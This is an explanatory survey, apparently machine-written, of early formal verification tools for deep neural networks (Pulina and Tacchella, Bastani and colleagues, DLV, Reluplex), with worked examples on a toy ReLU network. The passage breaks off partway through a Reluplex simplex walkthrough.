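# Early formal verification of deep neural networks, 2016 to 2017

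## What it means to verify a neural network, and what was possible before 2016

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precise requirement in every situation the requirement covers. Designers of hardware, software and communication protocols have relied on it for decades, but researchers applied it to neural networks much later. A neural network is a function with parameters that training fits to examples, and nobody writes down why it should behave well on other inputs. In 2016 and 2017 a few research groups, most from formal methods, aviation and adversarial machine learning, built the first tools that could prove statements about deep networks, which have several layers of computation between input and output.

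Their work is also relevant outside their own fields, to researchers and funders who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. A proof that holds for every input gives a kind of assurance that testing cannot. Whether this AI risk community overlooked a way to get guarantees, or had good reason to doubt it, depends on what the tools could prove and how large a network they could handle.

### Networks, tests and specifications

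A feed-forward network passes numbers through layers of nodes in one direction. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple non-linear function, the activation function, to the total. Modern networks usually use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU is active when its input is positive, and then outputs the input unchanged; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. In matrix form, layer i computes vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢvᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where Wᵢ holds the weights and bᵢ the biases. Nodes between the input and the output are called hidden nodes.

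*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains its method with a very small network, which will serve as an example throughout. The network has one input x and two hidden nodes, which compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The output y is their sum. The paper's equations make y the absolute value |x|, although its text says that the output always equals the input. For x = −0.5, the first hidden node gives 0 and the second gives 0.5, so y = 0.5. The two descriptions agree for x ≥ 0, so the error does not affect the paper's worked query, which only concerns inputs between 0 and 1.

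It does show how testing can mislead. Someone who believed that the output equals the input, and who tried x = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, would find that all five agreed, although the claim is false for every negative number. Testing a network of practical size leaves far more inputs unchecked. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take 256⁷⁸⁴ forms, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, and no finite list can cover all real-valued inputs. If ten thousand random inputs pass, failures are probably rare among inputs drawn in the same way, but this gives no assurance about an input that an opponent chooses.

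*Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, traces the revival of interest in verification to two papers, by Christian Szegedy and colleagues (2013) and Ian Goodfellow and colleagues (2014). They reported that a minimal change to a correctly classified input could make state-of-the-art deep networks misclassify it. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. The finding undercut the assumption that a network with high test accuracy also behaves sensibly close to its test points.

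To prove anything one first needs a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are allowed for which inputs. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard form. Choose a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs; the specification is then

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y,

where f is the function the network computes. A verifier is a program that tries to prove this for every x in X. A counterexample is an x in X whose output falls outside Y. Other kinds of statement are possible, for instance that two networks always give the same output, but when Leofante and colleagues sorted the literature in 2018 they found a single paper on that problem, and almost everything else had the form above.

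For classifiers, the most common specification is local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x₀ if it gives the same label to every input within a distance ε of x₀. Researchers often measure distance by the largest change to any single coordinate, so each pixel of an image may change by at most ε. In the example network, let the label be "large" when y ≥ 0.5 and "small" otherwise. At x₀ = 0.7 with ε = 0.1, the inputs and outputs both run from 0.6 to 0.8, so the label is always "large". With ε = 0.3, the range includes the input 0.4, which is a counterexample because its label is "small".

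Local robustness is useful partly because it can be specified formally, unlike "labels every cat as a cat", which would require a formula for the set of all images that show a cat. But a proof of local robustness at an image x₀ covers only a small neighbourhood of that image. It also doesn't show that the label is correct, since a network can be robust at x₀ while giving the whole neighbourhood the same wrong label.

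### Turning the question around

Verifiers of the kind that Katz and colleagues built search for an input that violates the specification, rather than checking inputs one by one. The program determines whether any values satisfy all of these constraints together: x lies in X, the network's equations connect x to y, and y lies outside Y. If the answer is "satisfiable", the value it found for x is a counterexample. If the answer is "unsatisfiable", which is the desired result, no counterexample exists anywhere in X and the specification holds.

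A claimed counterexample is easier for an outsider to check than a claim that none exists. Anyone can run the counterexample through the network, but accepting that none exists means trusting that the solver covered every possibility without error.

Take the specification that y ≤ 1.2 for all x between −1 and 1. The search is for numbers x, p, q and y such that

−1 ≤ x ≤ 1, p = ReLU(x), q = ReLU(−x), y = p + q, y > 1.2.

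All of this is linear except for the two ReLUs. A problem with only linear constraints is a linear program, and standard methods such as the simplex algorithm solve linear programs efficiently, even large ones. A ReLU does not fit into a linear program as it stands, but it does fit once one has settled whether it is active or inactive. If the first ReLU is active, then p = x and x ≥ 0; if it is inactive, then p = 0 and x ≤ 0. (The value 0 may belong to both cases, because both give the same output there.) Treating a ReLU as active in one subproblem and as inactive in another is a case split. Two ReLUs give four cases:

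| ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Inputs that fit the case | Output y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x | 1 |
| inactive | active | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | −x | 1 |
| active | active | x = 0 only | 0 | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0 only | 0 | 0 |

The value of y does not exceed 1.2 in any of the cases, so the constraints are unsatisfiable and the specification holds. If the specification had required y ≤ 0.8, the first case would have yielded a counterexample such as x = 0.9.

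Programs that automate this kind of reasoning existed long before anyone applied them to deep networks. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a logical formula, such as one about real-number arithmetic, can be satisfied. Leofante and colleagues describe the usual design, which has two components. The first ignores the arithmetic, treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable, and looks for a combination of truth values that fits the formula's logical structure. The second checks whether the chosen inequalities can all hold together. If they cannot, it returns the conflicting inequalities, and the first component adds a rule against that combination before trying again. The process ends when a combination passes the arithmetic check or when none remain. In the example, the first component might begin with both ReLUs active. The arithmetic check then finds that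 x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0 force x = 0 and hence y = 0, which conflicts with y > 1.2, so the solver discards that combination.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false specification proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Completeness does not limit how long the verifier may take. Checking all the cases of a ReLU network, with exact arithmetic in each, is both sound and complete.

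### Interval bounds and the growth in cases

A much faster method computes a range for each node, one layer at a time. If the value of every node in a layer lies between known limits, the weighted sum at a node in the next layer is largest when inputs with positive weights are at their upper limits and inputs with negative weights are at their lower limits. The opposite choice gives the smallest sum. Applying the ReLU to both ends of this range gives limits for the node's output, and the calculation moves on to the next layer. This takes little more computation than running the network a couple of times.

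For x in [−1, 1], the first hidden node receives a value in [−1, 1] and outputs one in [0, 1]. The second receives −x, which is also in [−1, 1], and outputs a value in [0, 1] as well. Adding these intervals gives [0, 2] for the sum, but its true maximum is 1. The bound is too high because the calculation doesn't account for both hidden nodes depending on the same x. A sum of 2 would need x = 1 and x = −1 at once. Interval bounds can therefore prove that y ≤ 2.5 but not that y ≤ 1.2, although both are true. They are sound and incomplete. They are also the crudest kind of relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that allows everything the network can do and possibly more. Much of the progress of late 2017 came from tighter relaxations, which keep part of the connection between nodes that interval bounds omit.

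Splitting the input range tightens the bound in this example. On [0, 1] the second hidden node receives only values from −1 to 0, so it outputs 0, and the bound on y becomes exactly 1. The same reasoning applies on [−1, 0]. Whenever a ReLU's input range lies entirely on one side of zero, its state is known and no case split is necessary. Fewer ReLUs can change state in a small neighbourhood, which is partly why local robustness with a small ε is much easier to prove than a statement about all inputs.

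Each ReLU that the bounds leave undecided doubles the number of cases, so n of them can require solving 2ⁿ linear programs. Twenty give 1,048,576 cases, which a computer can work through if each is small, but three hundred give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many combinations are impossible or nearly empty, like the last two rows of the table, but a solver still has to establish this, preferably for whole groups of combinations at once. Katz and colleagues report that an ordinary SMT solver given the ReLUs as plain either-or choices runs into this growth in practice and works only for very small networks. They also proved the problem NP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast on every instance.

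### The state of the art before 2016

Engineers who wanted to use neural networks in aircraft asked for guarantees well before adversarial examples were known. Leofante and colleagues mention attempts from 2001 and 2007, both intended for avionics. A 2003 survey, quoted in the blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016), concluded that such networks "do not fit into the current paradigms of software development and certification".

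The first program to verify a neural network automatically came from the University of Genoa, according to Leofante and colleagues, who include the program's two inventors. They regard the 2001 work as an analytical method rather than an algorithm. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) trained a network to predict one coordinate of the tip of an industrial robot arm from the angles of its six joints. All 141 training examples had coordinates between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, the region they considered safe for motion. The specification required the prediction to stay within given limits for every allowed combination of angles.

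Pulina and Tacchella's network had a single hidden layer of sigmoid nodes rather than ReLUs. A sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and no algorithm can decide every formula that contains such functions. They therefore enclosed the curve in boxes. The slope of σ is at most 1/4, so the curve rises by at most p/4 over an interval of length p. They could cover the whole curve by dividing the horizontal axis into intervals of length p and drawing a box of height p/4 over each one. A solver needs only linear arithmetic and logic to reason about the boxes. Because the boxes contain the curve, the real network stays within the limits whenever the boxed version does.

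The boxes allow outputs that the real network never produces, so a counterexample to the boxed version may be false. When the solver found a violation, the program therefore took the midpoint of the offending region and ran it through the real network. If the real output also broke the limits, the network was unsafe. If it did not, the program divided p by 1.1 to make the boxes slightly smaller and started again.

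The results show what such a tool adds to ordinary testing. When Pulina and Tacchella repeatedly left one example out of training and predicted it, the typical error was 2.4 centimetres and the worst was 12.3, which they considered very satisfactory for such a network. Yet the verifier found joint angles for which the prediction lay beyond 0.55 metres, 20 centimetres outside the range of the training data. The tightest limits it could prove were ±0.575 metres, about 64% wider than they wanted. They then added the false counterexamples to the training data, labelled with the network's own outputs, and retrained the network, which brought the provable limits down to ±0.45 metres. This procedure was a heuristic, and they warn that retraining on an extra example can also make previously provable limits unprovable.

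The network in these tests had three hidden nodes. Proving limits of ±0.65 metres took the solver 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05, and about 27 hours with p = 0.005. Starting with coarse boxes and refining them only when needed avoided most of that computing time here, but judging by these figures, the method would probably be impractical for a network that needs fine boxes at hundreds of nodes. Tacchella (2011), in *Checking Safety of Neural Networks with SMT Solvers*, tried the best solvers of the day on problems of this type and reported that the problems were hard for the solvers. Follow-up work in 2012 extended the approach to other specifications, including local ones, and according to Katz and colleagues it reached at most 20 hidden nodes. In *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”* (2016), a later post on the same blog, an outside reader called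 the 2010 network tiny and said it was "a bit boring" to prove that an output stays within a range.

Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues in Freiburg chose a more interesting property but met the same obstacle. *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2015) studies a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The network reads the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole, and it outputs the force to apply. The group tried to verify the closed loop, which is the network together with the system it steers, over time. They wrote out one copy of the network and of the equations of motion for each 20-millisecond time step, and used an SMT solver to check which states the cart and pole could reach. The solver worked by narrowing intervals. Given h = x + y, with h in [1, 9], x in [1, 3] and y in [4, 10], it deduces that h is at least 5 and y at most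 8, and it applies these limits to every other equation that contains h or y.

The simplest property to check was which states the system could reach from a given starting range. When the problem was translated directly, the solver took 660 seconds to check this for three time steps and exceeded the 900-second limit for four. Scheibler and colleagues then gave the solver special routines that treat the network and the physics as single blocks instead of hundreds of small equations. With these routines, it could check the same property for 500 steps (ten seconds of motion) in 75 seconds. For a harder property, whether the system can get into a particular set of states, their results stop at ten steps (a fifth of a second). They concluded that only "very basic safety properties" were within reach. The solver also could not handle differential equations, so they replaced these with a step-by-step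 numerical approximation, and any guarantee applied to that approximation rather than to the cart itself.

Ehlers (2017) reports in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* that the cart controller had 26 nodes. The image classifiers that had made deep learning famous by then had millions of parameters. Part of the difficulty in Genoa and Freiburg came from the exponential function inside the sigmoid, which ReLU networks do not contain. Each case of a ReLU network is exactly linear, so a solver does not need to approximate anything, and the only difficulty is the number of cases. Yet the earliest entry for ReLU networks in Leofante and colleagues' table of published work dates from 2016.

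## 2016: checking image classifiers around a single input

The researchers who took up ReLU networks in 2016 worked on image classifiers, one input image at a time. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) objected that defences against adversarial examples were usually tested with the same search algorithm used to build them. Researchers found adversarial examples with the algorithm, added them to the training data, retrained the network and ran the algorithm again. If it then found fewer examples, they concluded that the network had become more robust. But the network might have adapted only to that algorithm, and a different one might find as many examples as before. Bastani and colleagues wanted a measure of robustness that didn't depend on the search algorithm.

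### One linear region at a time

Their basic quantity is the pointwise robustness ρ(f, x₀), the smallest ε at which the network f stops being locally robust at x₀. In other words, it is the distance from x₀ to the nearest input with a different label. From it they define two statistics for a whole set of inputs, given a threshold ε:

- The adversarial frequency, Pr[ρ(f, x₀) ≤ ε], is the share of inputs that have an adversarial example within ε.
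- The adversarial severity, E[ρ(f, x₀) | ρ(f, x₀) ≤ ε], is the average distance to the nearest adversarial example among those inputs. Despite the name, a smaller value is worse.

Suppose the example network y = |x| assigns the label "large" when y ≥ 0.5. For the inputs 0.7, 0.55, 0.1 and −0.9, the distances to the nearest change of label are 0.2, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.4. With a threshold of 0.25, the adversarial frequency is 50% and the severity is 0.125.

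Computing ρ exactly means writing every ReLU as an either-or constraint, which leads back to the exponential number of cases. Bastani and colleagues gave this exact encoding and then simplified it. They ran the network on x₀, recorded whether each ReLU was active or inactive, and required it to stay in that state. The inputs that meet this requirement form a region around x₀ on which the network is exactly linear. Finding the nearest input in the region with a given other label is then a linear program. It minimises the distance to x₀, subject to the network's equations, one inequality per ReLU to hold its state, and inequalities that give the other label the highest score. Bastani and colleagues expected to find most adversarial examples in this region, because Goodfellow and colleagues had argued in 2014 that such examples arise from how linearly networks behave.

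They describe this restriction as, in some sense, the opposite of a relaxation. A relaxation includes everything the network can do, so finding no counterexample in it proves that none exists. A restriction covers only part of what the network can do, so any counterexample in it is real, but finding none proves nothing about inputs outside the region.

The effect appears in the example network if the second hidden node's output is multiplied by 3, so that y = x for positive inputs and y = −3x for negative ones. At x₀ = 0.1, the first ReLU is active and the second is inactive, as they are for all x ≥ 0. The nearest input in this region with the label "large" is 0.5, so the linear program gives a robustness of 0.4. The true value is about 0.27, because the output already reaches 0.5 near x = −0.17. A radius of 0.4 is therefore unsafe, since it includes the input −0.2, whose output is 0.6.

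The estimate can therefore overstate robustness but never understate it. To save time, Bastani and colleagues also searched only for inputs that received the label with the second-highest score at x₀, which can cause further overstatement. The linear program would prove local robustness only if the whole neighbourhood of x₀ lay inside the one linear region and someone solved it for every label. Katz and colleagues add that it is unclear what the method should do when x₀ puts a ReLU on the boundary between its two states.

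To save time, Bastani and colleagues also solved each linear program lazily, starting with only the equations and adding only those inequalities that the latest solution violated. This reduced the time per image from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds on LeNet, a network for MNIST, the standard set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits.

With a threshold of 20 brightness levels out of 255, they estimated LeNet's adversarial frequency at 7.15%. For comparison, the optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues gave 1.32%, and the fast gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues found one adversarial example among the 10,000 test images. All three methods can miss adversarial examples but cannot report false ones, so the highest figure is the closest to the true frequency. LeNet's test accuracy was 99.08%, so anyone relying on accuracy and the fast gradient method would have thought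 the network nearly flawless.

The retraining experiments supported the original objection to using one algorithm for both the training examples and the measurement. After two rounds of retraining on examples from the method of Szegedy and colleagues, the frequency fell from 1.32% to 0.99% when measured with that method, but the linear program still gave 6.97%. Retraining on the linear program's examples lowered its estimate to 5.03%, though the same objection applies to that figure. Measured with the older method, this network's frequency was 1.12%, slightly worse than that of the network retrained on the older method's examples.

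Bastani and colleagues tested a 23-layer network with 91.31% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Checking each image took 10 to 15 seconds. The adversarial frequency was 61.5%, and the average distance to the adversarial examples was only 2.82 brightness levels. Retraining reduced the frequency to 59.6%, and they concluded that a significant improvement would need new techniques.

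The method gives no guarantee for images where the linear program found no adversarial example within the threshold. Later researchers obtained guarantees by moving from one linear region to its neighbours. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019) shows how to compute exact pointwise robustness across many adjoining regions, and *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes a method that visits and verifies every region in a bounded set of inputs. Both methods are exact, but the number of regions can grow exponentially.

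### DLV: replacing a region with a finite set of points

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, wanted a guarantee for the whole neighbourhood of an input. Their group at Oxford had self-driving cars in mind, and the paper cites early work on AI safety as part of its motivation. They first described their tool, DLV (Deep Learning Verification), in October 2016 and published a revised paper in 2017.

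The user of DLV specifies a region around the input x in which, in their judgement, every point should have the same class as x. They also specify a set of manipulations, which are changes that should not affect the class. Huang and colleagues mention scratches, bad camera angles and weather as examples. In the experiments, a manipulation simply raised or lowered some of the values in one layer by a fixed step. A value that a manipulation may change is called a dimension. With d dimensions, each of which can go up, go down or stay the same, there are 3ᵈ − 1 manipulations.

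The search starts at x and applies manipulations one after another until it leaves the region. Huang and colleagues call the resulting sequence of points a ladder. If the search tries every manipulation at every point, the ladders form a complete tree. Each manipulation spans a box with the old point at one corner and the new point at the opposite corner, and together these boxes must cover the region. If the class stays the same along every ladder of such a tree, the network is "safe with respect to the manipulations". The tree is finite, so a computer can in principle check all of it, even though the region may contain infinitely many points.

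A theorem in the paper extends the result of the finite check to the infinite region. If the network is safe with respect to the manipulations, and the manipulations are minimal, then every point in the region has the same class as x. A manipulation is minimal if no finer manipulation inside its box leads to a class different from the classes at both ends. So if both ends of a minimal manipulation have the same class, no point between them has a different one.

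The theorem fails without this condition. In the original example network, a step of −1.4 from x₀ = 0.7 leads to −0.7. Both points are labelled "large", but every point strictly between −0.5 and 0.5 is labelled "small", so the step is not minimal and the check misses the change. Showing that a step is minimal requires knowing how the network labels the points between its ends, which is the original problem. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that computing minimal manipulations is not practical.

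For digital images, Huang and colleagues point out that pixel values are whole numbers, so no valid image lies between one brightness level and the next. A search in steps of one level would therefore cover every image in the region and would be a proof. They call this exploration "exhaustive, albeit impractical", because even if each pixel of an MNIST image could move by at most one level, there would be 3⁷⁸⁴ images to check, or about 10³⁷⁴.

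### Refinement through the layers

DLV therefore begins with coarse steps and makes them finer as it moves through the network. If it finds no change of class in layer k − 1, it chooses a region in layer k that, when mapped back, covers the region it has just checked. It also chooses steps small enough that a sequence of them can reproduce each step of layer k − 1. It makes both choices using Z3, an SMT solver, with formulas in linear arithmetic. DLV then checks the new points and continues to the next layer until it finds a change of class or reaches the output. If it finds a change in a hidden layer, it looks for an input image that produces those hidden values, and discards the point if none exists.

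The smallest experiment in the paper shows why the refinement matters. Huang and colleagues trained a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs each on 5,000 points to tell whether a point lies above or below a curve. It was more than 99% accurate. They then checked the square extending 1.0 in each direction from the input (3.59, 1.11). With steps of 1.0, the check in the input layer covers nine points: the centre, the four corners and the midpoints of the four sides. All nine had the same class, so the network counted as safe with respect to these manipulations, even though part of the square lay across the network's decision boundary.

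DLV then moved to the first hidden layer, where it selected nodes 17 and 19 of the 20 and allowed their values to vary by 3.6 and 3.52. The new steps gave a different set of points when mapped back to the input square, and one of those points had the other class. Stopping after the input layer would therefore have given a false assurance.

With only two inputs, one could also have used a finer grid from the start, since steps of 0.1 require just 441 points. The same spacing with ten inputs requires about 1.7 × 10¹³, so Huang and colleagues needed another way to decide where to look. But a "safe" result in a deeper layer is open to the same doubt as the one in the input layer. They write that they cannot confirm in theory that the refined steps are minimal. They also loosened the refinement rule, because exact refinement produced steps too small to search. Under the looser rule, a sequence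 of steps in layer k could miss the point it was meant to reproduce, as long as the point fell in the box between two successive steps no farther apart than a chosen precision. This precision was 0.1 for the small network and 1.0 for the image networks.

### Splitting the search into features

Even coarse steps produce too many combinations in an image network. If each of 150 dimensions can go up, down or stay the same, there are about 4 × 10⁷¹ combinations. Huang and colleagues therefore divided the dimensions into small groups, which they call features, and assumed that the features are independent. DLV can then work through the features one by one, so the numbers of combinations for each feature are added instead of multiplied. In the image experiments each feature had five dimensions, so 150 dimensions give 30 features with 243 combinations each, or 7,290 in total.

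The paper does not prove that features are independent in a trained network, but it cites earlier work suggesting that natural images have this kind of structure. If the predicted class changes only when certain values in two different features change together, a search that takes the features in one fixed order may never try the right combination. Huang and colleagues call this single-path search. DLV could also run a multi-path search, which explores many orders using a randomised method called Monte Carlo tree search.

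### What DLV did on image networks

The DLV experiments covered four image classifiers and ran on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. One classifier distinguished 43 kinds of German road sign. Another, VGG16, sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet competition.

| Network | Parameters | Dimensions DLV could change | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 600,810 | up to 150 of 21,632 in layer 1 | single-path |
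| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,250,858 | up to 500 in layer 1 | single-path |
| Traffic signs | not stated | up to 1,000 in layer 1 | multi-path |
| VGG16 | 138,357,544 | up to 20,000 of 3,211,264 in layer 2 | single-path |

DLV picked the dimensions whose values were furthest from the layer's average, on the theory that these carry the most explicit information. It let each one change by 1 in either direction and kept the layer's other values fixed.

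Most of the reported results are adversarial examples. For most of the MNIST images, DLV changed the network's classification by altering at most 100 dimensions, and for some by altering at most 30. Each took up to several minutes. On CIFAR-10, the search took between a few seconds and 20 minutes, and the changes were visible to people. The traffic-sign network classified a stop sign as a 30 speed limit with a confidence of 0.79 after about 20 minutes of manipulation. It took only seconds to get an 80 speed limit classified as a 30, with a confidence of 0.99. For VGG16, DLV changed 6,346 dimensions of a street-sign photograph, 0.2% of the layer, and the network classified it as a bird house. The validity of these results as counterexamples doesn't depend on minimality or on independent features.

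On MNIST, when Huang and colleagues limited the changes to 40 dimensions, DLV checked every layer from the first to the output and reported the network safe in each. This is the closest the image experiments come to a completed verification, but the check was exhaustive only within each feature and for steps of size 1. If the run used the settings listed for MNIST, it checked eight features in the first layer, with 243 combinations each. That is fewer than 2,000 combinations in all, whereas the 40 dimensions taken together have about 10¹⁹.

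For a second street-sign photograph, DLV reported VGG16 safe for changes to 20,000 dimensions of layer 2. In the picture's caption, the claim is only that the tool could not find an adversarial example. DLV searched along a single path and kept more than 99% of the layer's values fixed. A uniform, barely visible brightening of the photograph would probably change most of those values and so fall outside the search. The result is therefore much weaker than local robustness for the 138-million-parameter network.

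Huang and colleagues also compared DLV with two established attacks on 500 random MNIST images. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction increases the network's error. The Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA) uses derivatives to find the pixels that most influence a chosen wrong label, then changes them. DLV worked on the first hidden layer with single-path search. The L² column gives the average Euclidean distance for the adversarial examples found, and the L¹ column gives their average sum of pixel changes, both on the paper's own scale.

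| Method and setting | Images with an adversarial example found | L² | L¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| DLV, 75 dimensions | 52.3% | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| DLV, 150 dimensions | 79% | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| DLV, 450 dimensions | 98% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| JSMA, θ = 0.1 | 92% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| JSMA, θ = 0.4 | 99% | 0.11 | 0.02 |

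At the settings where all three methods nearly always succeeded, JSMA needed the smallest changes and FGSM the largest. DLV took one to two minutes per image, which Huang and colleagues consider similar to JSMA once they allow for JSMA's ten target classes. On another image, a handwritten 7, DLV's multi-path search found a slightly closer adversarial example than JSMA did (an L² distance of 0.14 against 0.17). DLV was therefore a competitive attack, though not clearly a better one. The comparison doesn't test whether DLV works as a verifier, because it counts only the adversarial examples each method found. At 75 dimensions, DLV found no adversarial example for almost half the images, although JSMA's success rate suggests that nearly all of them had one if other pixels could be changed.

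### The dispute over discretisation

Katz and colleagues published the ReLU solver Reluplex a few months after DLV first appeared. They objected that when DLV finds no counterexample, the result holds only on the assumption that the finite set of points correctly represents the continuous region. They wrote that their own method could guarantee that there are "no irregularities hiding between the discrete points".

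In their revised paper, Huang and colleagues replied that Reluplex does handle more general specifications but works only for ReLUs, whereas DLV also accepts other activation functions. Their main argument was that Reluplex might not cope with networks of practical size, because it encodes the whole network at once and Katz and colleagues had demonstrated it on networks with 300 ReLUs. Huang and colleagues put the number of ReLUs in their own MNIST network at 630,016. This looks too high for a network with two convolutional layers, the first of which has 21,632 nodes, but a much lower figure would still be far beyond 300. They also questioned whether handling continuous regions brought any benefit, since Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that linear behaviour in high dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples.

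That last argument is weak. It may explain why adversarial examples are common, but it gives no reason to think that a coarse set of points will include one whenever one exists, and in the paper's own two-dimensional example the points missed one. The defence based on whole-number pixels is better, since a camera never produces an image between two brightness levels. But it applies to a search that moves in single brightness levels, and the image experiments used steps of 1 in the real-valued outputs of a hidden layer. Katz and colleagues were right about what a "safe" result proves.

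Huang and colleagues fairly criticized Reluplex for its limits on network size, but their own method, DLV, had a similar problem. They conclude that verification with DLV is exponential in the number of features and "has prohibitive complexity for larger images". Only the search for adversarial examples, which can stop as soon as it finds one, worked on large networks.

Later surveys disagree about what DLV guarantees. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which Huang co-wrote, repeats the claim that DLV is guaranteed to find a misclassification if one exists, and adds that it scales to VGG16 despite its high complexity. Liu and colleagues consider it sound only when the search tree is minimal, and warn that their reimplementation builds the tree with a heuristic and so may not meet that condition. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022)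 finds that this kind of discretisation does not guarantee completeness and makes soundness hard to ensure.

Members of the Oxford group later found a way to draw conclusions about a whole region from tests at individual points. In *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) assume that the network is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its outputs change by at most some constant times the change in the input. In the original example network the constant is 1. The output at x = 0.9 is 0.9, so no input within 0.4 of that point can have an output below 0.5, and one test is enough to check the whole interval. If the constant is known, testing a sufficiently fine grid gives bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, with an error that depends on the grid spacing. Wu and colleagues note that every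 network with bounded inputs has such a constant, but that a tight value is difficult to estimate. A looser value requires a finer grid, and so more points. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, classify this later method as incomplete.

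## February 2017: Reluplex, a solver built for ReLU networks

Guy Katz, Clark Barrett, David Dill, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer released Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex", at Stanford University in February 2017. Unlike DLV, it covers every real-valued input in a region and needs no grid of test points.

In an ordinary SMT solver, the logical component chooses between the two states of each ReLU, which can mean trying 2ⁿ combinations for n ReLUs. Katz and colleagues moved the ReLUs into the arithmetic component instead. Their solver handles p = ReLU(s) directly as a constraint, alongside linear equations and inequalities. It delays choosing between the two states for as long as possible, and for many ReLUs it never has to choose.

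### The simplex method

Reluplex extends the simplex method, the standard procedure for linear constraints. Simplex works with a set of equations (the tableau) and, for each variable, a lower limit, an upper limit, and a current value. The current values always satisfy the equations but may break the limits, so the method keeps changing the values until all of them are within their limits.

Each equation in the tableau gives one variable in terms of others. In c = 2a − b, the variable c is basic, and a and b are non-basic. Simplex changes the values and the equations with two operations:

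- An update changes the value of a non-basic variable. Every basic variable that depends on it changes accordingly, so the equations still hold. If a rises by 1, c rises by 2.
- A pivot swaps a basic variable with a non-basic one by solving their equation for the other variable. Solving for a gives a = (b + c)/2. Now c is non-basic, and an update can change it directly. The same expression replaces a in all the other equations.

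When a basic variable is outside its limits, simplex searches the same equation for a non-basic variable that can move in the direction needed without leaving its own limits. It pivots the two, then updates the original basic variable to bring it back within its limits. This may push other variables outside theirs, which the method handles next.

Sometimes simplex cannot adjust any variable to fix a violated bound. Suppose c must be at least 6, while a is at its upper limit of 3 and b is at its lower limit of 1. Then c = 5, and no permitted change to a or b can raise it, so simplex reports that the constraints are unsatisfiable. With a suitable rule for choosing which variables to pivot, the method always finishes.

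### Repairing ReLUs one at a time

Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables. The backward variable is the ReLU's input, which depends on the previous layer, and the forward variable is its output, which feeds the next layer. For the example network, let s and t be the backward variables of the two hidden nodes, with p and q as their forward variables. The network is then

s = x, t = −x, y = p + q, p = ReLU(s), q = ReLU(t).

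Simplex can handle the first three equations. Reluplex initially treats s and p as independent, except that p cannot be negative, and does the same with t and q. It runs simplex until all variables are within their limits and only then checks the ReLUs. If p differs from ReLU(s), it repairs the pair, either by changing s to match p or by setting p to max(0, s). Only non-basic variables can be changed directly, so Reluplex may have to pivot first. A repair can push another variable outside its limits, in which case Reluplex runs simplex again. The search succeeds once all the limits and ReLUs hold at the same time.

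This back-and-forth may never end, because simplex can undo a repair that then has to be made again. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair and makes a case split when the count reaches five, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. The split creates two subproblems, one where s must be at least 0 and one where it must be at most 0. Waiting for five repairs is meant to limit splitting to the ReLUs that keep needing repair.

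Katz and colleagues demonstrate the procedure by searching for an input x between 0 and 1 for which the output y lies between 0.5 and 1. To put the network's equations into the form that simplex uses, they add three auxiliary variables:

e₁ = s − x, e₂ = t + x, e₃ = y − p − q.

Each of these has 0 as both its lower and its upper limit, so the original equations hold exactly when the auxiliary variables are within their limits. The auxiliary variables begin as the basic ones, and every variable has the value 0. The search then runs as follows:

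| Step | x | s | p | t | q | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Update y to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | e₃ = 0.5 |
| Pivot e₃ with p, return e₃ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | p differs from ReLU(s) |
| Repair the pair by raising s | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | e₁ = 0.5 |
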